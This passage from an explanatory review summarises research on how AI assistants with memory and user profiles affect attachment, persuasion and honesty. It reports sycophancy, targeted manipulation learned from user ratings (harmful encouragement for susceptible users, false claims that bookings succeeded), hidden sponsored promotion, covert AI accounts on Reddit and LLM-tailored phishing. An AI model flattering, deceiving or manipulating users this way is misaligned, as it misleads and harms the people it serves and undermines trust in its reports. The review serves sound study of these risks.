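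After the study, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking other people for personal advice than before, but people in the intake survey group were not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire feels more like a machine than one that remembers earlier conversations, which makes it a less natural substitute for a friend, but they didn't test this explanation. If it is right, memory could increase an assistant's influence indirectly, because people who consult their friends less have fewer chances to hear that the assistant is wrong.

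### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial in the UK, in which nearly 2,000 people talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations, whether people discussed their personal wellbeing or UK policy, and how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship.

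They controlled the last of these by adding a direction to the model's activations, much as Chen and colleagues did to make a chatbot treat its user as male or female. The chatbot was cold and formal at one end of the range, and at the other it joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had its own experiences.

Memory had little effect on users, although they noticed it. They rated how well the chatbot seemed to remember them at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for chatbots without memory. Memory had no clear effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their mental health. It moved their view of the chatbot from "tool" towards "friend" by 3 points out of 100, and their rating of how conscious AI in general seemed rose by 4.5 points.

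The chatbot's manner had much larger effects. Compared with the colder versions, the friendlier ones moved people 14.5 points towards "friend" and made AI seem 11 points more conscious. People also rated the friendlier chatbots 13 points more personalised, even when the chatbots had no memory. An assistant may therefore seem to know its user well without storing anything about them.

In the first conversation, people found the friendlier chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants also felt less and less understood over time. Yet they grew more attached. Each week, they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Their sadness grew with all the chatbots, and faster with the friendlier ones. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

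About 23% of participants grew more attached to the chatbot while liking it less. Friendlier chatbots produced one more such person for every 23 users than colder ones did. This classification depends only on the direction of each person's shift, so it includes people whose feelings barely changed.

Anna Gausen of AISI describes the pattern as addiction-like in a talk, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*. Kirk and colleagues are more careful, pointing out that a larger dose of an addictive drug usually makes people more dependent, whereas the most relationship-seeking chatbot put people off and a moderate one created the strongest attachment. The friendlier chatbots also had no measurable effect on mental health.

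Because people may not report their feelings accurately, the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time without earning more. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than the others had (66 out of 100, compared with 36).

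In a parallel trial, people talked to the chatbot only once. Their odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, which implies that roughly 28% did so. The researchers didn't assign people to the two trials at random, so the difference may have other causes. The friendlier chatbots didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones overall, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some people may have said goodbye only to be polite.

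Attachment is different from influence, and the trial's closest measure of influence is reliance, which combined people's desire to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and their use of its information or advice. Reliance was 2.7 points higher with the friendlier chatbots, and 8.6 points higher among people who discussed their wellbeing than among those who discussed policy. But advice about sleep is easier to act on than a debate about tax, so the 8.6-point difference may not reflect trust.

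Kirk and colleagues also ran weekly persuasion tasks about moral dilemmas and about donating part of a £5 bonus to charity. They left those results for a separate paper, which could show whether people who grow attached to a chatbot also become easier to persuade.

### The same arguments with a personal touch

If familiarity makes people trust an assistant, a few personal references might have an effect even in a single conversation. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested this with 407 people in the UK. Participants read that a fictional city planned to build a flood barrier and that experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. They decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to a chatbot, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

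The chatbot used the same counterarguments with everyone. For half of the participants, it explained the arguments with analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies. The researchers call this contextualisation. A chef might read a comparison with running a kitchen. The researchers also varied the tone, and the warm version added praise and emojis. The table shows by how many points participants' confidence in the experts fell.

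| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reference to the person's background | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| Explained through the person's background | 4.4 | 8.2 |

The plain chatbot had the largest effect. Adding warmth or personal references alone reduced that effect by more than 7 points. Adding both restored most of it, and the remaining difference from the plain chatbot could be due to chance. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references may have seemed out of place in a neutral tone. The references may also have diluted the argument, since they added about 21 words to each answer but no information about the budget. That would fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that facts about the issue were more persuasive than attention to the listener.

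The differences in confidence didn't carry over into decisions. Of the 291 people who had followed the experts and approved the budget, 57% rejected it after one conversation with the chatbot, which argued against it. This share was between 54% and 60% in all four groups, whether or not the chatbot knew anything about the person. Only 9.5% of those who had rejected the budget switched to approving it. The participants had no prior knowledge of the project and nothing at stake, which probably made them easier to sway.

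Neither warmth nor personal references changed how much people trusted the chatbot. People who saw it as honest and unbiased were more likely to reject the budget, but the researchers asked about trust after the decision, so some participants may have trusted the chatbot because it had already convinced them. Among people who considered the chatbot equally honest, those who felt more comfortable relying on it were less persuaded, losing less confidence in the experts. A user's warm feelings towards an assistant therefore don't necessarily make its arguments more convincing.

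### Can disclosure feed on itself?

Suppose a user tells her assistant about an argument with her sister. The next day the assistant's advice takes the argument into account, so she feels understood and tells it more. As its profile of her grows, its replies fit her better and she confides more. If her trust in it also grew each time, this feedback loop could gradually make her easier to influence.

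The evidence for the different links in this loop is uneven:

- **Memory leads to more disclosure.** The chat logs from the DeepMind trial support this, but only as an exploratory result.
- **More disclosure improves the profile.** An assistant with memory stores more as its user reveals more. But a longer profile isn't always more useful for persuasion, as Hackenburg and Margetts found with their political messages.
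- **A better profile creates closeness or trust.** Memory had no clear effect on closeness over five days, and over four weeks it made the chatbot seem only slightly more like a friend.
- **Closeness or trust makes people easier to influence.** None of these studies has shown this. The flood-barrier study found only correlations, and they pointed in different directions for different kinds of trust.

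The existing evidence therefore gives some support to the idea of a loop in which the assistant collects more and more information about its user, but it doesn't support the idea that the assistant's influence keeps growing too. The information alone could still be a problem, because a fuller profile is worth more to an advertiser or a thief.

Even if the loop is real, the profile wouldn't necessarily grow without limit. If every ten details led a user to share two more, those two would lead to 0.4 more, and so on, for a total of 12.5. Growth would be unlimited only if each new detail led to at least one more. No study has estimated how many more details each one leads real users to share.

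### Were the trials too short?

Participants in the DeepMind trial talked to a chatbot for about an hour and a half in total. Those in the UK trial who completed every session talked to one for 1 hour 40 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes. A regular user could pass both totals within a week or two.

Two studies suggest that five days isn't long enough. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people who already had an AI companion as they got to know a generic chatbot over a month. They came to respond to it more as they did to their own companion, but only from the third week. In the UK trial, most of the increase in sadness came at the end of the month.

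Small daily differences could also add up. In the DeepMind trial, closeness rose 0.03 steps per day faster with memory than without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the true figure could also be as high as about 0.09. At that rate, memory would add 2.7 steps on a seven-step scale over a month. The UK trial makes such a large effect unlikely, because four weeks of memory barely changed how people saw the chatbot. But that trial used a much weaker model than today's assistants, and a better model might use the same memories more effectively.

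More time could also reduce the effects. People got used to the friendlier chatbots within a month, and they may get used to being remembered too.

The design of the chatbots may matter more than the length of the trials. In a pilot for the DeepMind trial, the model sometimes brought more emotion into conversations than the user did, so Akbulut and colleagues instructed it not to. They also told it to use personal details subtly and to let the user guide the conversation. A company that profits from users' attachment could make the opposite choices. Models also often agree with users more as they learn about them, which could increase trust in a way these trials didn't examine.

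A more direct test would be to recruit people who have used an assistant for months and randomly switch off its memory for half of them. The assistant would then give everyone the same advice, some of it bad. If those whose assistant kept its memory followed the bad advice more often, the cause would have to be trust, because the advice would be identical.

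## Does personalisation lead assistants to mislead their own users?

An assistant can mislead its user even if nobody intends it to. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots made more false claims when told to persuade with facts, but most assistants have no such instructions. The more common danger is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Personalisation can make it worse, because a profile helps a model predict what a particular user wants to hear.

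### How an assistant learns to agree

Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down users give in ChatGPT. This training makes highly rated answers more likely, whether people liked them for being right or for being pleasant.

Suppose half of an assistant's users lean left and half lean right, and one of them asks whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs. A fair answer might be that modest rises seem to have had little effect on total employment, and that economists are less sure about large ones. The table shows what share of users would give a thumbs-up to this answer and to two slanted ones. (The numbers are invented.)

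| Answer | Left-leaning users | Right-leaning users | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The fair answer | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| "The job losses are a myth" | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| "It destroys jobs" | 30% | 80% | 55% |

If the model has no information about its users, the fair answer gets the best ratings, so training favours it. With a profile, the model can get better ratings by giving users on each side the answer they prefer. Its predictions of users' politics don't have to be very accurate. If they are correct with probability *p*, the slanted answers please 30 + 50*p* per cent of users, which is more than 60 per cent when *p* is above 0.6.

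Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had said the model seemed slightly off, but users in a trial liked it and OpenAI released it. Part of the remedy, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was to offer more personalisation features to give users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour.

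Memory was only one of several changes in that update, so the episode is better evidence about training on ratings than about profiles.

### Changing the emphasis or changing the facts

An assistant can adapt its answer to a user's politics without misleading them. The table shows three ways it could adapt the answer about the minimum wage.

| What changes | Left-leaning user | Right-leaning user | Is it misleading? |
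| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emphasis | Starts with higher pay for workers | Starts with higher costs for small firms | No, if both answers give the same main findings |
| Selection | Cites only studies that found no job losses | Cites only studies that found job losses | Usually, even if every sentence is true |
| Conclusion | "It doesn't cost jobs" | "It costs jobs" | Yes, for at least one of them |

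One way to tell whether personalised answers are misleading is to imagine two users who asked the same question swapping answers. The assistant misled both users if each would discover an important fact that their own answer left out, but neither if they would notice only a different tone or order.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* contains examples of both emphasis and selection. The researchers used either memory or custom instructions to give ChatGPT four opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters, on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They then asked it eight questions on other topics.

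When asked for the world's three biggest problems, ChatGPT put climate change first for the user with Democratic opinions in memory. It put environmental damage third for the user with Republican opinions in memory, and left it off the list when those opinions were in the custom instructions. ChatGPT told all the users that voter registration was necessary, but it didn't mention problems with the current system to the Republican users. It gave all the users nearly the same answer about the effects of climate change.

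The researchers didn't check the answers for accuracy. They also asked most questions only once per user, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Still, the pattern suggests that politics had more effect on what ChatGPT mentioned than on what it presented as true.

A model also has to know a user's politics before it can adapt to them. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, researchers at MIT and Penn State had 38 students each make an average of 90 queries to a chatbot over two weeks. The researchers then asked two models to explain one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, with and without the student's conversations in context. Students rated how similar each explanation was to their own views.

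On average, the conversations made no significant difference. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when it had inferred nothing. We should expect this if the model adapts to the beliefs it infers. But it doesn't show that the explanations were misleading, because a model can suggest a policy that someone likes without saying anything false about it.

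### Why memory can make models agree more

The same researchers found larger effects when they tested personal advice. They adapted ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all ten posters had behaved badly. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

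The table shows how often five models gave sycophantic answers without context, and the change in percentage points when they had a student's full conversations or a short memory profile drawn from those conversations.

| Model | No context | Full conversations | Memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
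| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

For the first three models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The researchers suspect this was because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Knowing the user well doesn't seem to explain it, since models that described a student's personality more accurately weren't more sycophantic towards them. Llama 4 Scout even became 15 points more sycophantic after reading conversations that had nothing to do with the user.

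These results don't fit the minimum-wage example very well. Almost everyone who asks "Was I wrong?" would like to hear "no", so a model doesn't need a profile to predict which answer will please them. The profile, or the instruction that came with it, may have made the models more supportive in general.

A memory system can also cause errors by storing the wrong part of a conversation. Suppose a user says that it's fine to read a partner's messages if you suspect them of cheating, and the assistant explains why it isn't. The system might store only "User thinks suspicion justifies reading a partner's messages". When the user later asks about a similar situation, the system gives the assistant the opinion but not the objections.

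*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated conversations in which users expressed mistaken beliefs about science, medicine or morality. The researchers compared models that had the full conversation with models that had only what one of three commercial memory systems had stored from it. They measured how often a model switched to the user's mistaken answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context.

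On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched its answer 5.7% of the time with the full conversation, but between 18.1% and 41.2% with a memory system. Claude Sonnet 4.6's switching rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with the worst of the three memory systems. The "correct" answers were the ones most people agreed on, since the researchers took their moral dilemmas from a collection that excluded controversial cases.

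With that system, it made almost no difference whether the assistant had challenged the user's mistake. Models switched about 42% of the time if the user had stuck to the belief, but only 7% if the user had accepted the correction, probably because the system stored mainly what users said.

Science and medicine were much less affected. GPT-5.2 switched 1.1% of the time with the full conversation and at most 3.7% with a memory system.

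### Three side effects in 13 models

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured sycophancy alongside two other side effects. Their test, PRISK, uses profiles with ten attributes, such as age, profession, health and preferences, and invented past conversations for each user. They asked 13 models the same questions with no information about the user, with the profile, with relevant memories, and with both.

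- **Irrelevant personalisation** means bringing up personal details that have nothing to do with the question. When a retired police officer asked what GDP measures, Claude Haiku 4.5 compared it to crime statistics. Another language model rated how well each answer avoided this.
- **Preference narrowing** means leaving out options that would be useful to the user. The researchers collected the suggestions that models gave to 50 different users, identified which were useful to each person, and measured what share of these the model mentioned to them over 20 attempts.
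- **Sycophancy** covers both siding with users who are in the wrong and slanting an answer towards their preferences. A language model rated how far each answer moved in the user's direction compared with a general one.

All three scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The table shows the averages across the 13 models.

| Side effect | No user information | Profile and memory | Drop in points |
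| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant personalisation | 100 | 54 | 45.9 |
| Preference narrowing | 81 | 40 | 41.7 |
| Sycophancy | 87 | 25 | 61.7 |

Wang and colleagues report these drops as percentages, but they are points on the scale. The language model gave ratings from 1 to 5, so the last drop, 61.7 points, is about two and a half steps on that 1 to 5 scale. It doesn't mean that 61.7% of answers became sycophantic. Only the figures for preference narrowing are actual percentages. On average, models mentioned 81% of the useful options without a profile and 40% with a profile and memory.

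The drops also overstate the harm. A model with no profile can't make irrelevant references to it, so it scores 100 almost automatically. Some of the options models left out may have been less useful than the ones they kept. And the sycophancy score falls when an answer moves towards the user's preferences, even though that can help a user who wants a recommendation.

The profile mattered more than the memories. The profile alone lowered the average sycophancy score from 87 to 31, while memories alone lowered it to 67. When the researchers reversed the preference in a user's profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides, so the models were responding to the profile's content and not just its presence.

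GPT-5.1 didn't become more sycophantic with a memory profile in the test with the students, but a later model, GPT-5.4, fell from 76 to 21 points in PRISK. A good result on one test of sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on another. The two tests measure different things, so these results don't show that OpenAI's models got worse.

Profiles had much less effect on questions with a settled answer. On standard tests of maths, common sense and general knowledge, they reduced accuracy by at most 4.3%. Together with the small effects that Bensal and colleagues found for science, this suggests that personalisation is more likely to mislead people about whether they behaved well or what they should do than about established facts. (Accuracy can also fall for a different reason, when models give worse answers to disadvantaged groups.)

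### What flattering advice does to people

Sycophantic advice is a greater concern because people often can't recognise it, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

The researchers first gave 11 models posts from the same kind of Reddit forum, in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. One poster had left their rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The Decoder reports that the top reply on Reddit said visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up.

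In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot that endorsed their behaviour or one that disapproved of it. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had been in the right, by 1.04 points on a scale from 1 to 7. They were also less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship, by 0.49 points.

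The effects were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict, perhaps because people change their minds more easily about a conflict they haven't experienced. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that the advice came from a human changed the effect on their judgement. The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which could explain part of the effect and would mean that they misled people mainly by leaving things out.

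These experiments didn't include a neutral chatbot, because the researchers found that people often took neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people more self-critical. The chatbots also had no user profiles, so the experiments measure the harm from sycophancy but not how much personalisation adds to it.

People rated the sycophantic answers as 9% to 15% better than the disapproving ones, and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Many called the chatbot "objective" or "fair". A developer who trains a model on these ratings would make it more sycophantic, even though the users believe they are rewarding good advice.

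### Manipulating only the users who are susceptible

A model trained on user feedback could learn to give bad advice only to the users who reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on its best- and worst-rated answers.

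In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage that 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by their background information, which suggested that the 2% were gullible or dependent on the therapist. The result held even when the background information didn't include their gullibility.

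A test that averages over all users can easily miss this. Even if the model gave harmful advice to every susceptible user, it would do so in only 2% of conversations. A standard benchmark might not describe any susceptible users, in which case the model would look completely safe. Indeed, the model did no worse on tests of sycophancy and toxicity than before the training.

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. In another setting, the model acted as a booking assistant and learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather.

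Real users would rarely give such clear signs of being susceptible, and their ratings would be less consistent. But a memory feature could supply similar clues. For instance, Daniel's late-night conversations might show that he is lonely and tends to follow advice.

Other research supports parts of this result. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which training on ratings from real people led models to mislead those raters about factual and coding questions. The GPT-4o update later showed that ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used assistant, although that assistant flattered users in general rather than singling out a few.

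Wang and colleagues also found little sign of targeting. They took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and tried each with 20 different user profiles. At least three quarters of the profiles led to sycophancy for 57.8% of the questions, while a quarter or fewer did for only 5.5%. Current models therefore seem more likely to flatter almost everyone than to single out vulnerable people. However, PRISK wasn't designed to find a small group that rewards harmful advice, so it could miss the behaviour that Williams and colleagues produced.

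### Can a model deceive without meaning to?

People disagree about whether sycophancy is a form of deception. On one view, deceiving someone requires intending to make them believe something false. A sycophantic model may have no such intention, only a tendency to produce the kinds of answers that people rated highly. If developers call this deception, they may look for a hidden plan when they should be changing how they use ratings. Calling it deception could also blur the difference between a lie and a mistake.

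The opposing view is that deception doesn't require intention. A hoverfly's stripes deceive birds into treating it as a wasp, though the fly intends nothing. The stripes became common because they fooled predators. In the same way, training can make a false reassurance common because it pleased the people who rated it. An honest mistake doesn't arise because it pleases people, and would displease users as often as it pleased them.

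Williams and colleagues looked for signs of intention by having their trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often supported manipulating people for their supposed benefit. In rare cases it included an openly harmful motive. This is only suggestive evidence of intention, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The researchers suspect that training had taught the model to produce excuses for whatever earned high ratings.

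If intention isn't required, the booking assistant's lies clearly count as deception, while flattery about someone's taste in curtains counts only if it leaves them with a false belief.

Errors that come from memory are harder to classify. Bensal and colleagues found that memories of a user's correct beliefs also helped models, which then corrected 72% to 87% of their wrong answers on moral questions and 38% to 43% on science. A model that follows a user's correct and incorrect beliefs alike may be treating them as evidence rather than trying to please the user.

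Developers could test this by attributing the same mistaken belief to the user's brother. If the assistant still repeats the mistake, it is probably treating the memory as evidence. If it corrects the brother but agrees with the user, sycophancy is the better explanation. Earlier research cited in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* found that models agree more with a belief when the user states it as their own than when it belongs to someone else.

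## How do companies and criminals use personal information to deceive through AI?

Companies and criminals can use AI to deceive people deliberately, whereas sycophantic assistants can mislead people without anyone planning it. For example, a company's shopping assistant might promote a sponsor's products while appearing impartial, or a criminal might use AI to write an email that seems to come from a colleague. Personal information can make these deceptions more convincing, but they may also succeed because victims don't know who is behind the message, or because each attempt costs so little that even a low success rate is profitable.

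In most of the experiments, tailoring added little, or the researchers didn't test it separately. The main exception is phishing, where one large study found that tailored emails got more than twice as many clicks as generic ones.

### Shopping assistants with a sponsor

A search engine's ads are separate from its ordinary results, so users can learn to skip them. In a conversation with a chatbot, the model that answers the question also chooses which products to mention and how to describe them. AI companies have a strong incentive to sell this influence, because their models are expensive to train and run. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) notes that major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content, despite earlier descriptions of chat advertising as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

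To measure how well such promotion could work, the researchers had 2,012 regular ebook readers in the US choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to one of four versions of a chatbot, which ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. The other three were told to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. Of these three, one was also told to hide what it was doing, and another came with a warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.

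| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The detection score is the average across everyone in the group.

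Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference on its own. The instruction to persuade caused the large increase, which was similar for all five models.

Most people chose a sponsored book even when they saw the labels, so the effect didn't depend on concealment. Hiding the promotion made it less effective, probably because the chatbot had to tone down its sales pitch. On average, the openly persuasive chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, compared with 29 more for the secretive one. Concealment mainly helps a sponsor avoid getting caught. Only 15% of people who used the secretive chatbot reported any bias, compared with 22% for the ordinary persuasive version.

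The experiment is less conclusive about whether labels work. Participants' sponsored choices were 5.7 percentage points lower with labels, but the published margins of error are consistent with anything from a slight rise to a fall of about 12 points. The researchers also tested the labelled chatbot a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants. Even with a 12-point fall, people would still choose sponsored books far more often than they did on the search page.

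The chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by making the alternatives sound worse. They were 55 percentage points more likely to add caveats or warnings to an unsponsored book, and 42 points more likely to describe it flatly. Users would find this hard to detect, because a warning that a novel starts slowly may well be true.

The chatbots also personalised their descriptions of sponsored books much more often. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of this personalisation, but the link was weaker than for caveats and flat descriptions. Because each model adapted its tactics to the user, these links don't prove that any one tactic caused the choice.

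The experiment also didn't test what a long-term profile would add. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations, and the researchers chose the sponsored books at random. Salvi and colleagues suggest that a real advertiser could sell more by matching products to people. But a well-matched product is also more likely to be one the user wants, so higher sales wouldn't necessarily mean more harm.

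The harm here was probably small. The catalogue came from lists of readers' favourite books, so a sponsored book was unlikely to be terrible. When the researchers offered people a dollar instead of their book, about a third kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. After people learned about the promotion, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with persuasive chatbots and by about 1 point in the search group. The harm could be much greater if a hidden sponsor were promoting a loan or a medicine.

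### Advisers with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) tested assistants that promoted harmful options. In the study, 233 people discussed fictional situations with GPT-4o. Some discussed purchases, such as a fitness tracker or weight-loss medication, and others discussed emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

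Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For a purchase, the harmful options were a product that didn't exist, one that cost more than the person's budget, and one with a low initial price but high subscription fees. Participants rated all four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

A neutral assistant tried to help the user. A second assistant had hidden instructions to steer the user towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same instructions and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as guilt and false urgency. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

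| Assistant | Purchases | Emotional problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the one that had a hidden aim, but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

The list of tactics didn't lead to more harmful choices, which suggests that a company could build a manipulative assistant without expertise in psychology. The list may also have made the manipulation easier to notice. Among people making purchases, 29% of those whose assistant had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim. Still, more than three quarters of the people who used either manipulative assistant found it helpful.

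The experiment doesn't show how much tailoring contributed. All three assistants had the participant's scores on a short personality test, but only the manipulative ones had instructions to look for weaknesses in them. The neutral assistant did much less harm with the same information, so a profile isn't dangerous by itself. The researchers would have needed a manipulative assistant without the scores to isolate their effect. They also didn't test an assistant that admitted its aim, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of concealment.

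The results probably overstate how often such an assistant would succeed in real life. Participants chose on behalf of a fictional person and had no money at stake. The products had no brand names, so participants couldn't look up reviews or rely on what they already knew. But the researchers also excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions, some of whom might be easier to manipulate. And Daniel's assistant, in the loan example, would know far more about him than ten personality questions could reveal.

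### AI accounts posing as ordinary users

Participants in those two experiments knew they were talking to an AI, but people in an experiment on Reddit thought they were arguing with other users. *Can AI Change Your View?* describes how researchers ran AI-powered accounts for four months from November 2024 on ChangeMyView, a forum where posters award a "delta" to replies that change their view. The University of Zurich's ethics committee had approved the experiment.

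The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply:

- **Generic replies** used only the text of the post.
- **Tailored replies** also used a profile of the poster. A language model inferred the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.
- **Forum-style replies** came from a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

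For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts and used another model to pick the best one. The tailored replies earned a delta 18.0% of the time, the generic ones 16.8% and the forum-style ones 9.0%.

The profiles therefore added 1.2 percentage points. The results cover 478 posts, or about 160 for each kind of reply if the groups were similar in size. With so few posts, the true difference could range from about 7 points in favour of generic replies to about 9 in favour of tailored ones. The researchers also excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts they replied to because the posts were later deleted, which could have skewed the results if deletion was related to the replies.

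Human replies earned a delta only 2.7% of the time. This comparison makes the AI look better than it was, because the human figure includes hasty comments, while each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts. But the generic replies also succeeded more often than 96% of the forum's most experienced persuaders, who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The AI's success therefore doesn't seem to have depended on knowing who it was talking to.

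Sounding like a regular member of the forum doesn't explain it either, since the forum-style replies did only about half as well as the generic ones. But concealment may still have mattered. Every account hid that it was an AI, so the experiment can't show whether people would have found a labelled AI's arguments just as convincing, or read them at all.

The researchers said that no user raised concerns that AI had written the comments. Asking an account whether it was AI might not have helped, because an AI model can lie. According to a summary of *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, the talk on AISI's research, AI systems beat people at deception.

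The experiment was itself deceptive. The users hadn't agreed to take part, and the researchers inferred sensitive details about some of them. The researchers argued that earlier studies relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed, so their results might not apply to ordinary life. They also said that a team member had read every comment to keep out harmful content, and that they would tell the forum after the experiment.

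Their first point is a good reason to study people outside the laboratory, but it doesn't answer the objection about consent. Checking the comments can prevent some harms, but it doesn't help a person who wanted to discuss their opinion with other people. Users who are told only afterwards can't refuse.

### Phishing emails written for one person

In a phishing email, the sender poses as someone trustworthy to get people to do something harmful, such as clicking a dangerous link or giving away a password. Spear phishing tailors the email to its target. Criminals used to have to choose between sending a generic email to thousands of people and researching a few targets by hand.

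*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI removes this trade-off. The researchers sent harmless phishing emails to 7,741 people as part of a university's security training. Their system searched the web for public information linked to each person's email address, and a language model used this to write an email. The table shows how many people clicked.

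| Email | Click rate |
| --- | --- |
| Generic | 3.9% |
| Tailored by AI | 10.0% |
| Tailored by people | 24.2% |

The generic emails did about equally well whether people or AI wrote them, so the tailored emails did better because of the personal information, not better writing. This is the clearest evidence from these experiments that tailoring helps deception succeed.

More information didn't always make the emails more effective. People with a low or medium amount of public information clicked most often, so a small online presence doesn't necessarily keep someone safe.

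An earlier experiment seems to show an even larger effect. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 people, mostly at universities. In the control group, which got an email adapted from ordinary spam, 12% clicked. When AI tailored the emails to each person, 54% clicked, or 56% if a human could correct the emails first. Emails written by human experts also got 54% to click.

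But the experts sent everyone in their group the same invitation to join a research project, designed to appeal to students of any subject. That single email did as well as individually tailored ones. The gap between 12% and 54% shows that a convincing email works better than spam, but it doesn't measure what an individual profile adds. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a difference of more than 20 points between the experts' email and the AI's.

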